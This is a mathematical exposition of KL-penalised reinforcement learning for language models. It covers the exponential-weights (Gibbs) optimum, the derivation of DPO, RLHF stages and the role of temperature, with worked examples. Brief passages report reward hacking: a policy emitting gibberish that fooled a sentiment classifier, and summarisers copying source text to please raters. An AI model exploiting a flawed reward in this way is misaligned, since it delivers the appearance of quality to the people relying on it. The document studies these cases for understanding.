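# KL-regularised policy improvement with a reference model, and its link to direct preference optimisation

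## Policies, reference models, rewards and KL divergence

KL-regularised policy improvement adjusts a model to score higher on some measure without drifting far from its earlier behaviour. Its best-known use is in training language models. A developer starts with a model that already writes fluent answers, assigns a score to each answer, and trains the model to maximise its average score minus a penalty. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained model's probability distribution over answers differs from the starting model's. In theory, the best trade-off between score and penalty has an exact formula, called the Gibbs policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular training method, is derived from this formula.

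### Whole responses as actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial which actions earn reward. Its policy is its rule for acting, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is a prompt x. The model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response y, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

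The usual treatment counts the model's whole response as one action with a single reward. The next prompt comes from a dataset and doesn't depend on what the model has just written, whereas a robot's action changes the room in which it must act next. Lambert notes that researchers sometimes call this a bandit problem. Treating the response as one action makes the mathematics much easier, because each prompt then has one enormous list of possible responses, each with one probability and one reward. The reward r(x,y) may come from a program that checks an answer or from a model that predicts human judgements. Theorists often just assume that a true reward function exists.

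A policy that maximises only the average reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several that tie, because an average cannot exceed its largest value. If only one response scores highest, the policy gives that answer every time it meets the prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that even a perfect reward would not prevent it. They grant that a single best answer may be all anybody wants in translation or summarising, but argue that a full distribution lets a developer measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's most likely output is often poor. The argument about uncertainty seems stronger, since the most likely output need not be the highest-scoring one.

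In an early example of collapse at OpenAI, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to continue passages from books so that a sentiment classifier would rate the result as positive. Without a penalty, the model answered three unrelated passages with the same string of gibberish, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. This example combines the sameness that Korbak and colleagues derive with a classifier that is badly wrong about text unlike anything in its training data.

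### KL divergence and its direction

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the definition is

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)].

For each outcome, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, then average these logarithms using P's probabilities as weights. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Let there be two outcomes, with P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5). Then

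KL(P || Q) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats,

KL(Q || P) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. As the example shows, swapping P and Q changes its value. This is one reason why "KL distance", which Lambert calls colloquial, is not strictly correct.

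Language-model training normally uses KL(π || π_ref), called reverse KL, which puts the policy first and the fixed reference model second. The average is therefore taken over responses that the policy produces. A response that the policy gives often and the reference model almost never gives makes the divergence large. Dropping a response that the reference model gives adds comparatively little. If the reference model gives two responses with equal probability and the policy gives only one of them, the reverse KL is log 2, or 0.693 nats, whereas KL(π_ref || π) is infinite.

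Calculating the KL divergence exactly is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible text, so developers estimate it from samples. The policy generates a response, and both models compute the log-probability of each token in it. The estimate is the policy's total log-probability minus the reference model's. The reference model doesn't need to generate any text.

### The reference policy and the penalised objective

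That fixed model is the reference policy, π_ref. Most often it is the model as it stood after supervised training on example answers; Lambert mentions earlier checkpoints from reinforcement learning as another choice. For a given prompt, the quantity to maximise is

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π || π_ref),

where the expectation E is over responses drawn from π, and training averages the whole expression over prompts. The weight β, called the temperature, sets the price of a nat of divergence in units of reward. (It has nothing to do with the sampling temperature that users adjust when they generate text.) Written out for a single response, the penalised reward is r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], so a response loses value as the policy raises its probability above the reference level.

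One reason to keep the policy near the reference is that the reward model learned from judgements of text produced by the reference or a similar model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy from straying too far from the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. They also note that the penalty preserves variety and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers, a reason that would apply even if the reward model were perfect. Ziegler and colleagues add that the penalty was part of the task in their style experiments, because they asked raters only about style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

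In the same sentiment experiment, Ziegler and colleagues also replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the output. The strings then varied a little but were still gibberish. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the entropy bonus as the special case of a KL penalty in which the reference is uniform. A uniform reference makes every string of tokens equally likely, so the penalty does not favour prose over nonsense. In the penalised runs, the text stayed readable because the reference was a model of English.

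A coding error in the same project illustrates how the reference model keeps text fluent while the reward steers its content. The error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, with the net effect that training still pulled the model towards natural language. The instructions had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote nothing else, in fluent text, however innocent the opening passage.

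The KL penalty also doesn't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing for outputs close to the reference model's. On summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues trained models with the penalty, and the models copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people. The researchers suspected that some raters were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Copied sentences are ordinary English, so a penalty for departing from ordinary English does little to discourage copying.

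Choosing β is hard because reward has no natural unit. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's output, then used β = 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they fixed a target divergence instead and adjusted β by at most 2% per step to bring the policy close to that target.

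### The three stages of RLHF

Most people first met this objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard version, which Lambert traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers (about 10,000 in Lambert's account). Next, people compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this stage. Finally, the fine-tuned model answers a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning updates the fine-tuned model to increase the penalised objective. Ordinary gradients can't pass through the sampling of discrete tokens, so developers have typically used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this stage. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so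 the divergence starts at zero and grows only as training finds gains in reward that outweigh the penalty.

To turn comparisons into a numerical reward, the second stage needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), averaged over the data, where y_w is the response the rater preferred and y_l is the one the rater rejected. Because the formula uses only the difference between rewards, adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes no prediction,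 so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. The model also treats disagreement between raters as noise around one common scale. Such disagreement is common. When members of Ziegler's team each picked the best of four texts, two of them agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Korbak and colleagues warn that such diversity makes the idea of a single true reward problematic.

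### Where the idea came from

The objective predates its use on language models. Control theorists studied agents that maximise reward while limiting their deviation from a prior policy, and called this KL control. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) traces that work to papers from 2007 and 2012. Researchers in robotics and general reinforcement learning used the same divergence for a slightly different purpose. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mulling and Altun (2010) observed that improving a policy often destroys information, which leads to premature convergence and implausible solutions. They limited the information loss at each update and obtained an exact update step.

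In *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) split each policy improvement into two steps. The algorithm first reweights the current policy's actions by an exponential function of their estimated value, then trains a neural network to match the reweighted distribution by supervised learning. They found the weight on the divergence penalty difficult to set because reward and divergence have no common scale, so they replaced the penalty with a hard limit on the divergence.

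In this algorithm the reference is the current policy, so it changes each round. The penalty limits the size of each step, but after many rounds the policy can be far from where it began. Language-model training usually keeps the reference fixed, so the penalty affects where the policy ends up as well as how fast it changes. In *Sequence Tutor*, an early example, Jaques and colleagues took a network trained on melodies, kept a frozen copy as the prior policy, and tuned a second copy to follow rules of music theory. They did the same for strings that encode drug-like molecules. Earlier projects had used the trained network only as a starting point, which reinforcement learning then overwrote. Listeners rated the tuned melodies as significantly more pleasing than the original network's, and a larger share of the molecules were valid.

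Ziegler and colleagues combined the fixed reference model with a reward learned from human choices. Using 5,000 comparisons, they tuned a model whose descriptive continuations raters preferred to the untuned model's 86% of the time. They already gave the exponential form of the optimal policy, but used it only to judge how well training had gone. InstructGPT followed in 2022, and in 2023 Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to train directly on preference pairs, which is DPO. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF implementations as of 2026.

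### A running example

The proofs use a case small enough to work by hand, with one prompt and three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 |

The reference model gives higher probability to responses with lower reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater would choose C over B 73% of the time and over A 88% of the time.

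A policy that copies the reference has an average reward of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 and no penalty. A policy that always answers C gets the maximum reward of 2, but its divergence from the reference is log(1/0.1) = 2.303 nats. With β = 1, its penalised score is 2 − 2.303 = −0.303, which is lower than the reference's score of 0.5. A policy that gives each response a probability of one third has an average reward of 1 and a divergence of 0.241 nats, so its score is 0.759, higher than both.

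## Proof that the penalised objective has an exponential-weights solution

In the running example, a policy that gives each response a probability of one third scored 0.759. The best possible score is 0.768, and the policy that reaches it is the Gibbs policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to one. Physicists call Z the partition function, and in their version of the formula the reward is minus an energy and β is a temperature. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula's use in control theory to Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

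### The proof

Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The reward r(y) is the same number as β log exp(r(y)/β). Writing it that way lets the two sums merge:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the denominators added up to one. They add up to Z instead. By the definition of π*, each denominator equals Z π*(y), and since Z is the same for every response it comes out of the sum:

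J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*).

The policy now appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so J reaches its maximum, β log Z, at π = π* and nowhere else. (That property has a one-line proof of its own. For any positive u, log u ≤ u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. Put u = π*(y)/π(y) and average under π, and the result is −KL(π || π*) ≤ 0.)

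Rafailov and colleagues prove the formula by this route. The last equation contains more than the location of the optimum, because subtracting J(π) from the maximum leaves

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π || π*),

which Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GIST*, state for every policy at a finite divergence from the reference. Any policy's shortfall is therefore β times its divergence from the Gibbs policy.

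For the running example with β = 1, the calculation looks like this.

| Response | Reference probability | exp(reward) | Product | Gibbs policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.279 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.1 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.343 |

The products sum to Z = 2.154. Mean reward rises from 0.5 under the reference to 1.064 under π*, at a divergence of 0.297 nats, so the score equals log Z = 0.7675 up to rounding. The uniform policy's divergence from π* is 0.008 nats, and its score is lower than the maximum by the same amount. Always answering C has a divergence of log(1/0.343) = 1.070 nats from π*, which lowers its score to −0.303.

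The proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses, chosen separately for each prompt. A neural network shares its parameters across prompts and may be unable to express π*. The identity still holds for every policy the network can express, so the best of these minimises KL(π || π*) averaged over prompts. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that the exponential form comes from the objective, not from PPO or any other training algorithm. Practical algorithms optimise approximations to the objective, and the proof does not guarantee that they reach its optimum.

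### The same result by Lagrange multipliers

Calculus gives the formula too, and Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, sets out the steps. Add a term λ(1 − Σ π(y)) to J, to enforce that the probabilities add up to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β − λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) times a factor that is the same for all responses, and that factor must be 1/Z. The objective is strictly concave, so this stationary point is the unique maximum.

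The derivative also shows that, at the optimum, every response has the same penalised reward, r(y) − β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]. In the running example, A has reward 0 and gains 0.768 because the policy makes it rarer than the reference does. C has reward 2 and loses 1.232 because the policy makes it 3.43 times as common as the reference does. A, B and C all have a penalised reward of 0.768. If one response had a higher penalised reward than another, moving a little probability from the other to it would raise the objective.

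### What follows from the formula

For any two responses, Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

Two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds that the reference gave them. A response with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its reward, since any policy that produced it would have infinite divergence from the reference. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, but very small probabilities have a similar effect. Suppose a program marks answers 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This raises a 1% success rate to 99.6%, but raises a success rate of one in a million to only about 2%. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to reach answers that the reference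 rarely produces, attributes the limited exploration of KL-penalised training to this multiplication.

Conversely, every response the reference can produce keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL-penalised generator cannot collapse to a deterministic policy. This is true of the exact optimum, but that optimum can still put nearly all its probability on one response. If C's reward in the running example rises from 2 to 12, the Gibbs policy gives C 99.99% of the probability. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove the general version for groups of responses that share a solution strategy. They show that the optimum's probability on the best group gets arbitrarily close to 1 if that group's lead in reward is large enough relative to β.

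Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the optimal policy. If each reward in the example rises by 5, every product grows by a factor of e⁵. Z grows by the same factor, from 2.154 to about 320, so the probabilities stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove this as a lemma. It matters because preference data cannot determine the constant. Two reward models that make identical predictions about raters' choices therefore have the same optimal policy.

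Mean reward cannot fall below the reference's. Applying the gap identity to the reference itself gives

mean reward under π* − mean reward under π_ref = β [KL(π* || π_ref) + KL(π_ref || π*)],

and neither divergence can be negative. In the example, 0.297 + 0.268 = 0.564 after rounding, the whole of the improvement. The gain is zero only if all the responses that the reference produces have the same reward. With a network that cannot express π*, a weaker guarantee survives. The best available policy still scores at least as well as the reference on average over prompts, provided that the network can express the reference, but mean reward may drop on some of them. In either case the guarantee concerns the reward in the formula, which may be a poor measure of quality.

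Finally, Z must be finite, a condition that *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes in its theorem. Z is always finite if rewards have an upper limit, but it can be infinite otherwise. Suppose the reference produces a response of n tokens with probability 1/2ⁿ, for every n from 1 upwards, and the reward equals the length. With β = 1, the terms of Z are (e/2)ⁿ, which grow with n, so Z is infinite. No best policy exists, because a policy that always writes n tokens scores n − n log 2 ≈ 0.307n, which increases without limit as n grows. With β = 2, the terms shrink geometrically, so Z is finite and the theorem applies.

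### Why nobody computes Z, and what happens token by token

Z is easy to compute for three responses, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens each, which is too many to sum over. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference, so it can be estimated by sampling, but a few rare responses may dominate the average. With the 0-or-1 reward, β = 0.1 again, and a reference that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the true Z is about 23, and 96% of it comes from the correct answers. A sample of 100 responses has about a 90% chance of containing no correct answer, in which case the estimate is 1.

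Reinforcement learning can do without Z, because β log Z doesn't depend on the policy and so drops out of the gradient. Methods that fit the formula directly need some substitute. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, starts from the equation

β log Z = mean reward under π_ref + β KL(π_ref || π*),

which in the example reads 0.768 = 0.5 + 0.268. The unknown π* is still on the right, so Zhang puts the model in training in its place. If the model class contains π*, the resulting loss is zero at π* and at no other policy. The price is that the prompt's mean reward must come from somewhere, and a single response cannot supply it.

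A language model writes one token at a time, so it's useful to know what the Gibbs policy does at each token. Huang, Zhao and colleagues define Z(s), for a partial response s, as the average of exp(r/β) over the ways in which the reference might complete it. Then the probability of the next token a is

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × Z(sa)/Z(s).

Multiplying these factors along a whole response cancels the intermediate Z(s) terms and leaves exp(r/β)/Z(x), which matches the formula for whole responses. V(s) = β log Z(s) is the soft value of the partial response. The policy gives a token a higher probability than the reference model does exactly when adding the token raises the soft value.

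Suppose responses A and C both begin with "The" and B begins with "It". The reference starts with "The" 70% of the time and then continues to A six times out of seven. The average of exp(r) is 1.913 after "The" and 2.718 after "It", which gives soft values of 0.649 and 1. The soft value at the start is 0.768. The Gibbs policy therefore begins with "The" only 62% of the time, even though C, the best response, begins that way, because the reference usually continues "The" with A, the worst response. After "The", the policy raises the probability of C from 14% to 55%. The soft value after "The" is higher than the average reward of 0.286 because exponentiation gives good completions extra weight.

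Taking logarithms of the token formula gives β log [π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = V(sa) − V(s). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) treats this difference as a reward for the individual step, although the only real reward comes at the end. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as an advantage, the amount by which an action's value exceeds the state's value, and the policy becomes π_ref exp(advantage/β) with no separate normaliser.

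The choice of advantage in that expression matters. Standard reinforcement learning estimates the ordinary advantage from average rewards, then solves a small penalised problem at each token. Zhang notes that the product of these token-level solutions generally isn't the Gibbs policy for whole responses, whereas soft values recover that policy. In the example, ordinary averages give A, B and C probabilities of 0.239, 0.467 and 0.294, whereas the Gibbs policy gives B 0.379. The cancellation along a response also assumes that the current text and the chosen token determine the next state, which is true for plain text but not for an agent that calls a tool with random output.

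### Where the exponential comes from

The exponential form depends on the direction of the divergence. Suppose the penalty were forward KL, β KL(π_ref || π), with the reference first. The Lagrange condition would become r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) − λ = 0, with solution

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one, and exceeds the largest reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the same form. With reverse KL, the derivative of the penalty contains the logarithm of π/π_ref, and undoing a logarithm yields an exponential. With forward KL, the derivative contains π_ref/π, and undoing that yields a reciprocal.

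In the running example with β = 1, λ is 2.208 and the forward-KL optimum is (0.272, 0.248, 0.480), compared with (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) for the Gibbs policy. The reciprocal puts more probability on the best response, and B falls below its reference probability under the forward penalty although its reward is above average. *EMA Policy Gradient* also shows that a forward penalty with reward r has the same optimum as a reverse penalty with reward −β log(λ − r), up to a constant. This transformation keeps the rewards in order but widens the gaps near the top, so rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 0.60 and 2.36.

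The two penalties also differ on responses that the reference never gives. If we add a response D with reward 3 and zero reference probability, the Gibbs policy gives it zero probability. Forward KL is an average over the reference's responses, so putting probability on D raises the penalty only by taking probability from the others, and the optimum gives D 55%. If the penalty is meant to keep a policy away from text the reward model has never been tested on, reverse KL is the safer choice.

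### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of some evidence and renormalises. Here the reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood and the Gibbs policy is the posterior. To make this precise, they take β = 1, introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether the output is optimal, and define the probability of "yes" given response y as exp(r(y)). A probability cannot exceed one, so every reward must be zero or negative. If a largest reward exists, subtracting it from every reward meets this condition without changing the policy.

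In the running example, the shifted rewards are −2, −1 and 0, which give probabilities of "yes" of 0.135, 0.368 and 1. To condition on "yes", one can draw a response from the reference, keep it with its probability of "yes", and otherwise discard it and draw again. About 29% of draws are kept, and these follow the Gibbs policy exactly. The penalised score, computed with the shifted rewards, is a lower bound on the overall log-probability of "yes", and the gap is KL(π || π*). Statisticians call maximising such a bound variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior.

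Beyond the algebra, this mainly separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A developer who wants a model never to swear could define the target by giving weight 0 to responses with swear words and weight 1 to all others, which leaves the relative probabilities of clean responses unchanged. Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to approach a target, and discarding samples at generation time, as above, is another. Fan describes a further option: sample from the reference, weight each sample by exp(r/β) and train on the weighted samples as in supervised fine-tuning. This minimises KL(π* || π), the divergence in the other direction, and has the same optimum if the network can express π*. A poor result can come from a bad target or from a bad approximation, and the remedies differ. Korbak (2024) shows in his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*,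 that matching a target distribution is strictly more general than RLHF, which is a special case of it.

Korbak and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning isn't a good framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that the divergence must explain the success of the usual recipe, because maximising reward without a divergence leads to collapse, while minimising a divergence without reinforcement learning works about as well as the usual recipe. This does show that the penalty is essential. But since J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*), maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to minimising the divergence from π*, and the two descriptions have the same optimum and the same gradient. The choice between them seems to depend on which leads to better methods.

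The Bayesian reading also doesn't explain β. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood comes from a model of how the data arose. A Bradley–Terry reward models comparisons between responses, which doesn't make exp(r/β) the probability of an observation. Fan therefore calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on settings such as this one.

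They also say they cannot explain why mean reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training, a pattern Bai and colleagues found in 2022. The Gibbs formula implies such a law close to the reference. For large β, the gain in mean reward is about σ √(2 KL), where σ is the standard deviation of reward under the reference. In the running example this predicts a gain of 0.517, and the true gain is 0.564. But the approximation covers only small departures from the reference, and Bai and colleagues saw the pattern throughout training.

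### Repeating the update

Some algorithms replace the reference with the improved policy after each round. If every round reaches its exact optimum with the same reward, then

π₁ ∝ π_ref exp(r/β), π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref exp(2r/β),

and after k rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(kr/β). This is the Gibbs policy for the original reference at temperature β/k, as *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) also proves. The procedure goes by the name of policy mirror descent. Two rounds at β = 1 take the running example to (0.072, 0.268, 0.660), with a mean reward of 1.587 and a divergence of 1.061 nats from the original reference. One round at β = 0.5 gives the same numbers. If the reward changes between rounds, as it does when developers retrain the reward model, the exponents add, so k rounds equal one round at β/k with the average of the k rewards.

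With a fixed reference, more training brings the policy closer to a single Gibbs policy, whereas repeatedly resetting the reference to the current policy keeps lowering the effective temperature and moves the policy towards maximum reward. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) accordingly treats the choice of reference as a way to choose between the penalised and unpenalised objectives.

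How fast the policy's mean reward approaches the maximum depends on p₀, the reference's probability of giving a best response. After k rounds the policy is optimal at temperature β/k, so its penalised objective at that temperature is at least as high as that of a policy that samples only best responses, in the reference's proportions. That second policy earns the maximum reward and has a penalty of (β/k) log(1/p₀), so the mean reward after k rounds is within β log(1/p₀)/k of the maximum. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves this bound for the average over prompts. In the example, p₀ is 0.1, and after two rounds the bound is 1.151 and the actual shortfall is 0.413. If p₀ is zero, the bound is infinite and no number of exact rounds will produce a best response.

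A compromise is to penalise divergence from both the current policy and the original reference. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) gives the update in closed form, with α as the weight on the original reference and η as the step size. For a single response with a fixed reward, it becomes

π_new ∝ π_ref^(αη) × π_old^(1−αη) × exp(ηr).

Each round keeps a fraction 1 − αη of the accumulated tilt and adds η times the reward. Starting from the reference with α = 1 and η = 0.5, the multiplier on the reward goes 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, and approaches 1. The policy converges to the Gibbs policy with temperature α, so repeated small steps no longer drive the temperature towards zero.

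## What theory says about the temperature

The objective is the mean reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, so moving the policy one nat further from the reference improves the objective only if it raises the mean reward by more than β. A larger β therefore keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference.

Reward and temperature enter the Gibbs formula only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Rewards of 0, 4 and 8 with β = 1 give the same policy as the running example's rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β = 0.25, so a reported value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of the reward.

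### From the reference to the best response

As β grows without limit, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and the Gibbs policy approaches the reference. As β shrinks to zero, the responses with the highest reward get all the probability, divided in proportion to their reference probabilities. In the running example, only C has the highest reward, so C gets all the probability. If B also had a reward of 2, the limit would be 75% for B and 25% for C, because the reference gives B three times as often. If β were exactly zero in this tied case, however, every mixture of B and C would earn the maximum, and the objective would not favour any of them.

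Between the limits, it helps to write λ for 1/β and m for the mean reward under the Gibbs policy. Differentiating the Gibbs formula with respect to λ gives

dπ*(y)/dλ = π*(y) (r(y) − m),

so a response gains probability when its reward is above the current mean and loses probability when it is below. Multiplying by r(y) and summing over responses gives

dm/dλ = Σ π*(y) r(y) (r(y) − m) = variance of the reward under π*.

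Variance is never negative, so mean reward rises as β falls, unless all the responses have the same reward. In the running example, the variance is 0.45 under the reference, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.06 at β = 0.25, where mean reward rises slowly because almost every response is already C.

The same calculation gives the divergence of the Gibbs policy, KL(π* || π_ref) = λm − log Z. Its derivative with respect to λ is λ times the variance of the reward. The derivative of m is the variance itself, so dividing the second derivative by the first gives dm/dKL = 1/λ = β. At the optimum, β is therefore exactly the rate at which mean reward rises per additional nat of divergence.

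| β | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL (nats) | Shortfall from 2 | β log 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.50 | infinite |
| 4 | 0.522 | 0.335 | 0.143 | 0.62 | 0.016 | 1.38 | 9.21 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.06 | 0.297 | 0.94 | 2.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 | 1.94 | 2.02 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| towards 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.303 | 0 | 0 |

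B's probability first rises and then falls. Its reward is 1, so it gains while the mean is below 1 and loses after that.

### Penalties and caps

No policy with the same divergence as the Gibbs policy, or less, can have a higher mean reward. If one did, it would also have a higher penalised score, and the Gibbs policy has the highest. Each β therefore gives one point on the frontier, the curve of the highest mean reward available at each divergence. The slope of the frontier at that point is β, so the frontier flattens as β falls. In the running example, the first 0.297 nats raise mean reward by 0.56, and the last 0.28 nats raise it by 0.06.

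A developer could cap the divergence instead of penalising it. With a cap of 0.5 nats, the best policy in the running example is the Gibbs policy with a divergence of 0.5, which has β = 0.77 and a mean reward of 1.24. Each cap between zero and 2.303 nats has one matching β, and raising the cap above 2.303 nats has no effect.

A fixed cap on the divergence and a fixed β still respond differently to a change in reward scale. If a new reward model gives scores ten times as large, the fixed cap leads to the same policy as before, whereas the fixed β acts like a β ten times smaller. The two methods can also differ across prompts. A single β applies the same penalty per unit of divergence to every prompt, so the policy moves furthest from the reference model on the prompts where moving increases the reward most. A cap on the average divergence over prompts has the same effect, but a separate cap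 for each prompt generally implies a different β for each.

### What the penalty costs in reward

Suppose the only goal were raw reward. The earlier bound for repeated updates, applied to a single round, limits how far the Gibbs policy's mean reward m falls short of the highest reward, r_max:

r_max − m ≤ β log(1/π_ref(best)).

If several responses tie for best, π_ref(best) is their total probability. The last column of the table gives the bound for the running example. The bound is always valid but often loose. For example, the actual shortfall at β = 0.25 is about a tenth of the bound.

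Much of the slack comes from ignoring the divergence that the Gibbs policy avoids. At the optimum, every response has the same penalised reward, so the shortfall is exactly β {log [π*(best)/π_ref(best)] − KL(π* || π_ref)}. At β = 1, this is 1.232 − 0.297 = 0.935.

With a pass/fail reward of 1 or 0, the Gibbs policy multiplies the reference's odds of passing by exp(1/β). Its pass rate reaches 50% when 1/β equals the logarithm of the reference's odds against passing. This happens at β = 0.22 for a reference that passes once in a hundred attempts, and at β = 0.07 for one that passes once in a million. The pass rate changes quickly near that point. If the reference passes 1% of the time, the optimal pass rate is 60% at β = 0.2 but already close to 100% at β = 0.1, so reducing β further gains almost nothing on such a prompt.

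### How much variety survives

Responses with equal reward keep the same relative probabilities they had under the reference model. In a pass/fail task, the temperature therefore controls how often the policy passes, but not the relative probabilities of the correct answers.

When rewards are graded and β is small, small differences in reward produce large differences in probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, consider two responses that the reference model gives equally often and whose rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the better response is e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely as the other under the optimal policy. They conclude that the usual settings often define a target with little variety, so even an algorithm that found the optimum would give one kind of answer.

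When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, a single temperature makes them equally likely:

β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)).

In the running example, the most likely response is A when β is above 1.44, B when β is between 0.91 and 1.44, and C when β is below 0.91. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation with two groups of good responses, one with reward 0.75 and the other with reward 1 but a lower reference probability. The formula predicted that the more likely group would change at β = 0.132, and under the trained policy it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

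GX-Chen and colleagues show that a flexible distribution can match both peaks of a two-peaked target under either direction of the KL divergence. The usual textbook description, in which reverse KL is mode-seeking (it settles on one peak) and forward KL covers all the peaks, holds when the fitted distribution is too simple, such as a single bell curve fitted to that target. In the penalised objective, changing the direction mostly changes the target itself. A forward penalty also keeps equally rewarded responses in their reference proportions, as the forward-KL formula in the previous section implies.

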